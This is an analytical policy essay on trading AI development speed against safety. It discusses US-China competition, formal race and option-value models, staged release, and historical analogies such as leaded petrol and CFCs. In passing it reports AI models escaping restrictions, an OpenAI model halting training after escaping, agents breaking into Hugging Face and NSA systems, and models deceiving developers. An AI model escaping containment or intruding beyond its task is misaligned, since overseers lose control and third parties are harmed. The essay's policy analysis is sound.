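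More recent estimates still disagree. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic scored 83.4. Models with such similar scores can still differ greatly in ability if the questions that remain unsolved are the hard ones. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Epoch's estimate that two recent models were six to seven months apart, and suggested that the gap might grow to nine months.

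A reasonable central estimate of the lead is about seven months. A delay of a few weeks would not erase it, but a delay of a year probably would.

Tom's Hardware attributes China's recent trouble to tighter US rules on renting out advanced chips and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks chips. The United States can protect its lead in these ways without giving up safety requirements. One requirement, strong security for model weights, directly helps preserve the lead.

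### China's warnings and suspicions

The Chinese government acknowledges the danger of losing control of AI. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) adds that he said China was improving its AI laws and regulations, and that the authorities had just released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. The announcement matters less than how strictly China will turn these recommendations into law.

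In November 青原 (2026) gave a starker warning in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

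The essay does not propose slowing down. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), calls for safety red lines and human control, but also for room for industry to experiment. It proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", so at least one Chinese developer is pursuing the automation of AI research that worries safety researchers most.

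Many in Beijing also suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for one in September, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". The state newspaper Global Times, in *Targeting China’s AI*, accused him of wanting to widen the gap first and negotiate afterwards. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) think that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (The Insider) reports that China's minister of state security made a similar complaint about countries that cite national security to restrict technology.

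This reading suits the Chinese government, but it has some basis. A slowdown combined with chip controls would preserve the US lead, so although the controls give the United States time to be careful, they make China less willing to be careful too. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) sensibly argues that governments should take Amodei's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching US companies or escalating the rivalry.

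The way Chinese companies release their models is better evidence for the premise. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack when British and American testers asked it to, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download its weights. If a Chinese developer released a model as capable as Mythos 5.2 on the same terms, criminals everywhere could use it. This is a good reason to want careful developers to lead, but it supports American leadership only if American developers stay careful.

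Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", although China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

### A mathematical model of a race

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. The same reasoning applies to competing companies. Financial Express gives the example of OpenAI deciding that a model needs six more months of safety tests while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed.

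Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, presented a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

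A less cautious team can therefore beat a more capable one. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.9, while a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. The less capable team wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

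Two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1, with *µ* = 2) who don't know how capable either of them is will choose the same safety level *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so it gains *sε*/2. But the cut also makes the half of races it would have won anyway riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The loss is larger than the gain whenever *s* is below 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

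If each team now learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it can win only by taking chances. Each team settles on a safety level of half its capability (*s* = *c*/2), where neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the risk rises from zero to one in three.

If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the gap between them determines the outcome. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, for example, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without risking defeat. At 0.4, its rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

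Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases gives the following risks of disaster.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Cutting corners matters more (*µ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |

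More knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger, but full openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. The model covers only knowledge of capabilities, such as a public ranking of US and Chinese AI systems, which might encourage both sides to take risks. It does not include audits, which could make an agreement possible by confirming that a rival has kept its safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

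The model gives only limited support to the claim that restraint by one side is useless. In it, all of the risk comes from the winner's lack of precautions, and a leader who is far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win. If both sides know the gap and it is at least *e*, the risk is zero. Nobody can convert a seven-month lead into the model's units, but the larger the US lead, the weaker the case for haste.

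Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only vague information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions gradually. The model also has a single winner, whereas several companies now have similar AI systems and any of them could have an accident. It has no government that could require a minimum level of safety from everyone. Safety is purely a handicap in the model, although customers may prefer an AI system that doesn't exceed its instructions.

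The followers in the model also learn nothing from the leader. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, though several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers somewhat. But they would still have their own research, so a long American pause could let them catch up and then take the lead.

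### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Some people argue for speed even without a rival, because AI could make everyone richer and healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. He stresses that his risk figures are made up to show how the trade-off works.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. Under these assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. That eventually happens because, as people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters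 more.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they are, so society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however much income grows, so society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

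Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, where all the risk comes at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Income becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk, because people who are already comfortable would gain little from more wealth. Economists mostly use values above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing.

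The last column is the best support for the claim that delay causes deaths. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra income does, so they can outweigh a large risk to life. Concern for future generations can support either caution or speed. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls to 3% or less for γ of 2 or 3 if AI brings only wealth. It rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too.

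But Jones compares using AI with never using it, while the question under debate is whether to use it somewhat later. On his figures, about one person in 200 would die because of a year's delay in halving the death rate. So a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, leaving aside lost income and counting only people alive now. A defender of speed can fairly ask what developers would do with that year, since a delay that taught them nothing would only lead to more deaths. Jones himself says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

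His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Most people would consider extinction worse, so they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

Jones's later work is less favourable to speed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that people's usual willingness to pay for safety implies that each person would spend about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) estimates this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. A society that valued life highly enough to want AI's medical benefits quickly would also want to spend heavily on making AI safe.

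### Badly aimed rules

The Foundation for American Innovation makes a good case that regulation is holding AI back. It argues that the biggest barriers are mostly old rules, written without AI in mind, in fields such as health care, finance and education. The rules are especially heavy in physical industries such as manufacturing and power transmission. An AI system that could design many new drugs would achieve little if the approval process could not handle them.

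This argument supports reforming drug approval and building permits, but it gives little reason to oppose requiring frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities. The Foundation doesn't use it that way. It has long recommended basic monitoring of the leading AI companies, and it says that omitting or delaying relevant information "shouldn't even be an option" for them.

The worry about incumbents applies more directly to frontier rules. Financial Express warns that expensive compliance could keep smaller competitors out. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run Global Times, accuses leading US companies of talking about risk in order to shut out those competitors. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws partly address this objection, but a challenger just above them would still find an outside audit harder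 to afford than Google would. Legislators could help by paying for some of the testing and by basing the duties on how dangerous a model is.

Common rules can also reduce the commercial disadvantage for companies that already practise safety. If every developer has to run the same tests, none loses customers to a rival that skips them. Foreign rivals could still skip the tests unless their countries adopt similar rules.

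### What safety has cost developers so far

Several developers have delayed their work for safety or security reasons in 2026, and these delays show roughly how much time some precautions took.

| Delay | Who decided | What it held up | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Release | About two months (April to June) |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Release | Two weeks |
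| Withdrawal of Anthropic's top models | Commerce Department | Use by customers | 19 days |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI | Training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's next training run | Anthropic | Training | Six weeks |

These delays resulted from companies' own decisions or from the government's informal pressure and export controls, not from the safety laws in California or the European Union. They are therefore weak evidence of how much delay written safety rules cause.

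In a race between countries, delaying a model's release does less harm than delaying its training. Anthropic could keep using and improving Mythos while customers waited, although it lost sales and some of its lead over other companies. The wait also gave defenders time to repair weaknesses that Mythos could exploit. Persuasion's article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

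The training delays are short compared with the US lead. Six weeks is about a fifth of seven months, and the country as a whole may lose less than that, because another American developer may be just as close to the frontier. Safety requirements also did not cause all of the lost time. OpenAI stopped work with its most powerful models in September because one of them had escaped its restrictions, and better containment might have prevented the interruption.

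Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% extra. If a company had a fixed supply of chips and monitored everything it ran, it would have about 17% less computing power for the work itself (1 − 1/1.2). If progress were proportional to computing power, the company would lose about two months of progress a year. The real loss should be smaller, since research also depends on ideas and people's time.

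These figures are for fairly mild requirements. A rule that stopped development until a company could confidently rule out misalignment would be far more burdensome. METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic's August report came close to confidently ruling it out, and nobody knows how long doing so would take.

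## Can fast deployment lock in consequences that nobody foresaw?

A government that puts speed first can promise to fix problems when they appear, but this assumes that people will still be able to change course by then. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change at first, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, engineers could easily have redesigned the car, but they could not foresee the air pollution it would cause.

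Regulators have managed to control some technologies, so Collingridge's dilemma cannot be literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that predates today's AI models, finds that regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, or when a few competent organisations run it and can build in precautions, as in civil aviation. They have struggled when the harm occurs through a newly discovered mechanism, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is so loosely defined that rules fail to cover what they were meant to.

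Frontier AI belongs partly in all of these groups, although the article puts AI in the last one. A model that helps criminals break into computers does a familiar kind of harm, and only a few companies can train one. A model that deceives its developer is something new. The effects of AI on schools or jobs depend mostly on how people use it.

### How early choices become permanent

The economist Paul David explained one way lock-in happens in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rivals with more sensible layouts were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers used QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

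David identified three causes. First, the parts of the system, here the keyboard and the typist's training, had to fit together. Second, each new user made the standard more attractive to the next, which economists call increasing returns. Third, people could not recover what they had already invested. Because retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, manufacturers fitted their keyboards to the skills typists already had.

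W. Brian Arthur, another economist, showed how such a process can settle on the worse option. In an example that Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technique B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The two would be equal if each had 30 adopters, and with 90 adopters B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time, so B never gets the users that would make it better. In AI, B might be a way of building models that makes them easier to monitor but less capable at first.

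Critics doubt that such lock-in happens often. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, its best-known rival. They also argue that people who can see that a rival technology is better have ways to bring about a switch. For instance, its owner could sell it below cost until enough people used it.

Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was not an accident. Early typewriters tended to jam when a typist struck neighbouring typebars in quick succession, and QWERTY kept the typebars for common letter pairs apart. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letter pairs that risk a jam occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

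So QWERTY is a poor example of a market choosing badly, and Britain's small coal wagons are a better one. According to research that Puffert cites, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, yet the small ones survived until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. The railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced, and many of the wagons belonged to others.

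Puffert replies to the critics that people often cannot foresee which option will turn out better. That is especially true of AI. Still, the critics are right that a high cost of switching does not prove that anyone is stuck, because people may switch anyway if the alternative is good enough.

### What people could not undo

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI, because nobody can recall the copies. When export controls restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's top models in June, the company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models worldwide. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose this ability once they publish the weights, though he thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Defenders can eventually fix the software flaws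 that an open model finds, but they cannot fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model later, but withdrawal does not undo what people have already done with it. If someone has used the model to make and release a virus, shutting down the model will not stop the virus from spreading. Being able to withdraw a model therefore prevents a harm only if the developer notices the danger before the harm occurs.

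Dependence on AI can usually be reversed, but this gets harder with time. A bank could cope with a withdrawal like the one in June if it can return to its old software or switch to another company's model, but it might not if it has rebuilt its work around one model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may never be able to stop using chatbots, even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning. "Never" may be too strong, but teachers, pupils and examiners would all have to change their habits together, which is the difficulty David described.

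Data centres are a weaker case of lock-in. Once a company has paid for a building full of chips, it has a reason to keep using them even if something better comes along. Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. The same chips can also run a safer model. A country that builds too many data centres may waste a lot of money, but it does not commit itself to a particular way of using AI.

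Lost skills are harder to replace than machines. If programmers stop reading code because AI writes it, a company can retrain them while it still employs people who can read it. Once those people retire, rebuilding the skill could take years, during which the company would have trouble checking what its AI systems were doing. Regular practice without AI would preserve the skills at a modest cost.

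The political power of incumbents may be the main reason an expensive change becomes impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how economic and political interests form around a technology and become committed to its continued use. AI companies already have some influence in Washington, where pressure from industry leaders reportedly delayed the June order on testing. Each year of fast growth gives them more customers, employees and investors who would lose from a new restriction, which makes a promise to regulate later less believable.

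### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how the chance to learn should affect an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of land development, but the reasoning also applies to the release of an AI model.

Suppose a society can deploy a model now or wait for one period. Deploying now brings an early gain *g* of 10. With probability *p*, the model has a hidden harm that would cause a net loss *L* of 200. If the harm exists, waiting reveals it with probability *q*. The society never deploys the model if waiting reveals the harm, and otherwise deploys it after the wait.

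The benefits of a harmless model in the second period are the same either way, so the comparison can leave them out. Deploying now is worth *g* − *pL*. Waiting gives up the early gain but leaves only the harm that the society fails to discover, so it is worth −*p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Waiting is better when *p* is greater than *g*/(*qL*). With a gain of 10, a loss of 200 and a *q* of 1, waiting is better if the chance of harm is above 5%.

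The last column of the table shows what happens if people can undo the deployment quickly enough to limit the loss to 20.

| Chance that waiting reveals a harm (*q*) | Waiting is better above this chance of harm, if the loss is 200 | The same, if the loss is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | Never |
| 0% | Never | Never |

Waiting is useful only if someone learns from it. Whether a release can be undone can matter as much as the chance of harm. With these figures, and assuming that waiting would certainly reveal any harm, a society could reasonably release a model it can withdraw even at a 40% chance of harm, but it should not publish the same model's weights at a 6% chance.

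If the chance of harm is 10% and waiting is certain to reveal it, the information saves an average of 20, while waiting loses 10. A planner who works only with averages misses this saving, because the expected harm is the same at either date. Economists call the saving the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that ignoring it biases decisions towards immediate development. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be the right one. In this example, immediate deployment is best if the chance of harm is 2%.

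Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back. The best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case because the technology's capacity to do damage grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies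 in the distant future that a short delay loses little of it. As the version published in 2024 makes clear, this result holds only if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a sound basis for a recommendation, because they depend on rough guesses and the model leaves out rival countries and any way to prevent misuse. The model also concerns how widely an economy uses AI, not how fast laboratories improve it. It gives only limited support for short delays because it assumes slow learning. Under its assumptions, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. A six-month delay is much more useful if researchers spend it testing the AI model than if everyone only watches for trouble.

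Acemoglu and Lensman's point about incentives depends less on the numbers. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt a dangerous technology too early, and they may start in the wrong industries. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that floods a democracy with false information. One remedy they suggest is to let low-risk industries use the technology freely while delaying the most dangerous uses.

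### What people learn only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns equally fast whether or not it uses the technology, though they admit that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to notice it the more widely they use AI.

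Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a hidden harm, if it exists, would do 40 of damage in each period of full use. A society that expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But if full use reveals the harm by the end of the first period, and people can then stop, the society should try AI whenever the chance is below 40%. When the chance is between 25% and 40%, the first period does more harm than good on average, but the society learns whether to continue.

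In Gans's model, irreversible adoption calls for more caution, but not necessarily for waiting entirely. In an example with a 20% chance of harm and equal weight on the model's two periods, it is best to start by adopting AI at two-thirds of full scale.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, false information and threats to cybersecurity. He is probably right that we can learn about many of these only through use, because no laboratory can show what will happen when millions of schoolchildren have a chatbot. Widespread use is a much worse way to learn about catastrophes. A year without an engineered pandemic is weak evidence that a model cannot help cause one, and the first clear evidence that it can might be a pandemic. Developers should learn as much as they can about such dangers from controlled tests.

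Fisher and Hanemann ask how much use is needed to get the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, if a thousand users would reveal most of a model's problems, its developer has little reason to start with a hundred million.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from the passage of time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains relatively more than society from success or suffers relatively less from failure. The regulator limits how widely the company may deploy or develop the technology at each date, and adjusts later limits as evidence arrives. The company may go slower than the limit, because a company that chooses to do so probably knows something worrying.

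The paper proves that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Under some further assumptions, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof supports expanding a technology in steps, but it does not establish how large the steps should be. It also assumes that the regulator can work out the right limit from what it knows, which no government can yet do for frontier AI.

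### Caution can become permanent too

Restrictions also create groups with an interest in defending them. Britain's coal wagons survived partly because of old regulations that protected the mines and other wagon owners from the railways. The rules made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, but by the early twentieth they required the railways to carry outdated wagons or pay heavy compensation, which helped make modernisation unprofitable. A hurried AI rule could last just as long, and so could the federal government's secret review process.

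Restriction can also concentrate power. If only a few approved companies may build advanced models, they gain profits and political influence, and everyone else depends on their judgment and security. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents instead of relying on restrictions on who can build AI. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, whose largest effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be normal.

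Much of what they recommend is worth doing whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Better software security and DNA screening both help, whichever model an attacker uses. But slow adoption is less reassuring when an attacker can use a model before hospitals or banks adopt it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the public had access to the most capable of them. Restriction can also support resilience, because resilience takes time to build and a delay like Anthropic's with its Mythos-class models can provide that time.

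### Releasing a model in steps

A safety framework can use these arguments without settling how dangerous AI is. It should have the developer release a model in stages, starting with isolated tests and limited use by staff, then a small group of outsiders, and finally the public. Each stage should have a stated purpose, such as finding out whether users can get past the filters, and the developer should expand access only after it has an answer. Expanding access on a fixed timetable, regardless of the results, would lose most of the benefit.

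Before each stage, the developer should list what it could not undo. It should also rehearse withdrawing the model, given how slowly OpenAI stopped its training run in September. Hospitals, banks and other critical services should show that they can keep working if a model becomes unavailable. Publishing the weights should come last and face the strictest test, because the developer cannot reverse it, whatever later evidence shows. For the most dangerous models, that may mean never publishing the weights.

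Both permissions and restrictions need review dates. A permission to use a model in a sensitive setting should expire unless the developer can show from experience that the use is safe enough. A restriction should expire unless officials can show that the danger remains, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for emergency orders. Rules against irreversible steps are an exception. For example, a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights should last until someone decides to lift it, because if officials missed a renewal deadline and the weights were published, they could not be recalled.

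## What do earlier technologies show about speed and safety?

People who want AI to move fast often cite the early internet, while people who want more caution cite leaded petrol or nuclear weapons. Each side can find a technology whose history supports its view, but an analogy is useful only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases. For example, inspectors slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by tracking scarce materials, and a similar approach might work for AI because its developers need advanced chips, which are also scarce. The fact that both technologies frighten people doesn't help a government decide how to control AI.

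Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and argues that a comparison can help even when two technologies differ a lot, for example by showing why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. She is right that comparisons can help governments avoid such policies, but a government that wants to copy a policy still needs the mechanism that made it work to apply to the new technology.

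Four questions help to show whether it does: could people see the harm early, could they reverse it, who bore it, and could anyone test the technology before use?

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had seriously considered the question, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant hallucinated and died within about a week.

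In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded gasoline that lasted less than seven hours. The United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) list General Motors' research chief immediately after the opening officials. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of public use without reported poisonings showed the fuel was safe. Few people knew that the manufacturer was paying him as a consultant. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but he feared that such restrictions would halt the progress needed "if we are to survive among the nations".

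A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that wider use might create new dangers and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for all the research on it.

They also said that no alternative existed. But Midgley himself had promoted alcohol blends in 1921, and about two dozen other industrial countries were using them by 1925. Alcohol was expensive, and Midgley put the cost of making it from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives at the conference, but this never happened. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the safety of leaded petrol.

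US regulators began reducing lead in petrol in 1973, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. By the time sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996, lead levels in American children's blood had fallen by 70%, according to the EPA (1996). UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

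McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 on average. These figures include lead from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source for decades. The researchers had to infer exposure before 1976 from petrol sales. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, report that lead from old petrol still makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's air, and expect soils to stay contaminated for centuries.

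AI resembles this case in one way, because the seller controls most of the evidence and can present a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. Hayhurst's 27 months were far too short to reveal the harm from a poison that builds up slowly. The history supports independent research that continues after release. It gives less support for banning a technology on suspicion, because doctors in 1925 already knew that lead was toxic.

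### CFCs

Midgley also invented the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. This time nobody had good reason to worry at first. CFCs replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and they passed the obvious safety tests because they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974, more than 40 years after their introduction, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) confirms that man-made substances were its primary cause.

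Governments then moved quickly, adopting the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and later amendments turned its partial cuts into a phase-out. Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* reports a reduction of nearly 99% in banned substances. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone shortfall over the Antarctic peaked at 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). Weather affects the size of the hole in any single year, so the long-term trend is better evidence of recovery.

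The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol exempted chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, assuming that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this exempt use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. An exemption for AI models that companies use only internally could fail in the same way if it rested on an untested assumption that such models stay contained.

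Supporters of speed can fairly cite CFCs as a global problem that people fixed after it appeared. But a few large companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer cannot always replace a dangerous ability with a harmless one that does the same job. Unlike CFCs, copied model weights also do not break down over time.

### The internet and encryption

The US government paid for much of the early internet, then handed its main research network to private operators in 1995. In July 1997 the Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated the digital economy at about $2.6 trillion in 2022, or a tenth of US output. Nobody can say how much of that growth required light regulation, since the country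 also had plenty of investors, universities and customers.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) calls the early internet perhaps the best case for governance led by the private sector, but also points out its drawbacks. Engineers might have made online censorship harder if they had designed the system of website addresses differently from the start, an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Fraud also grew, and the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024.

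The comparison between the internet and AI fails mainly because people expected different dangers from them. As Vermeer notes, the internet's designers saw no obvious threat to life or national security, whereas AI developers have warned of catastrophe. The light-touch policy is a good model for AI that recommends films or drafts letters, but it was not meant for technologies whose makers thought they might kill many people.

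Over the same years, the government tried to restrict encryption, the software that scrambles messages, and mostly failed. In the 1970s, academics invented public key cryptography, which let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency feared losing the ability to intercept foreign communications. It tried to stop public funding for the research, then warned organisers that a scientific conference might break arms-export rules. After a public row, the agency and academics reached a rough agreement in 1979 on when security reviews were legitimate.

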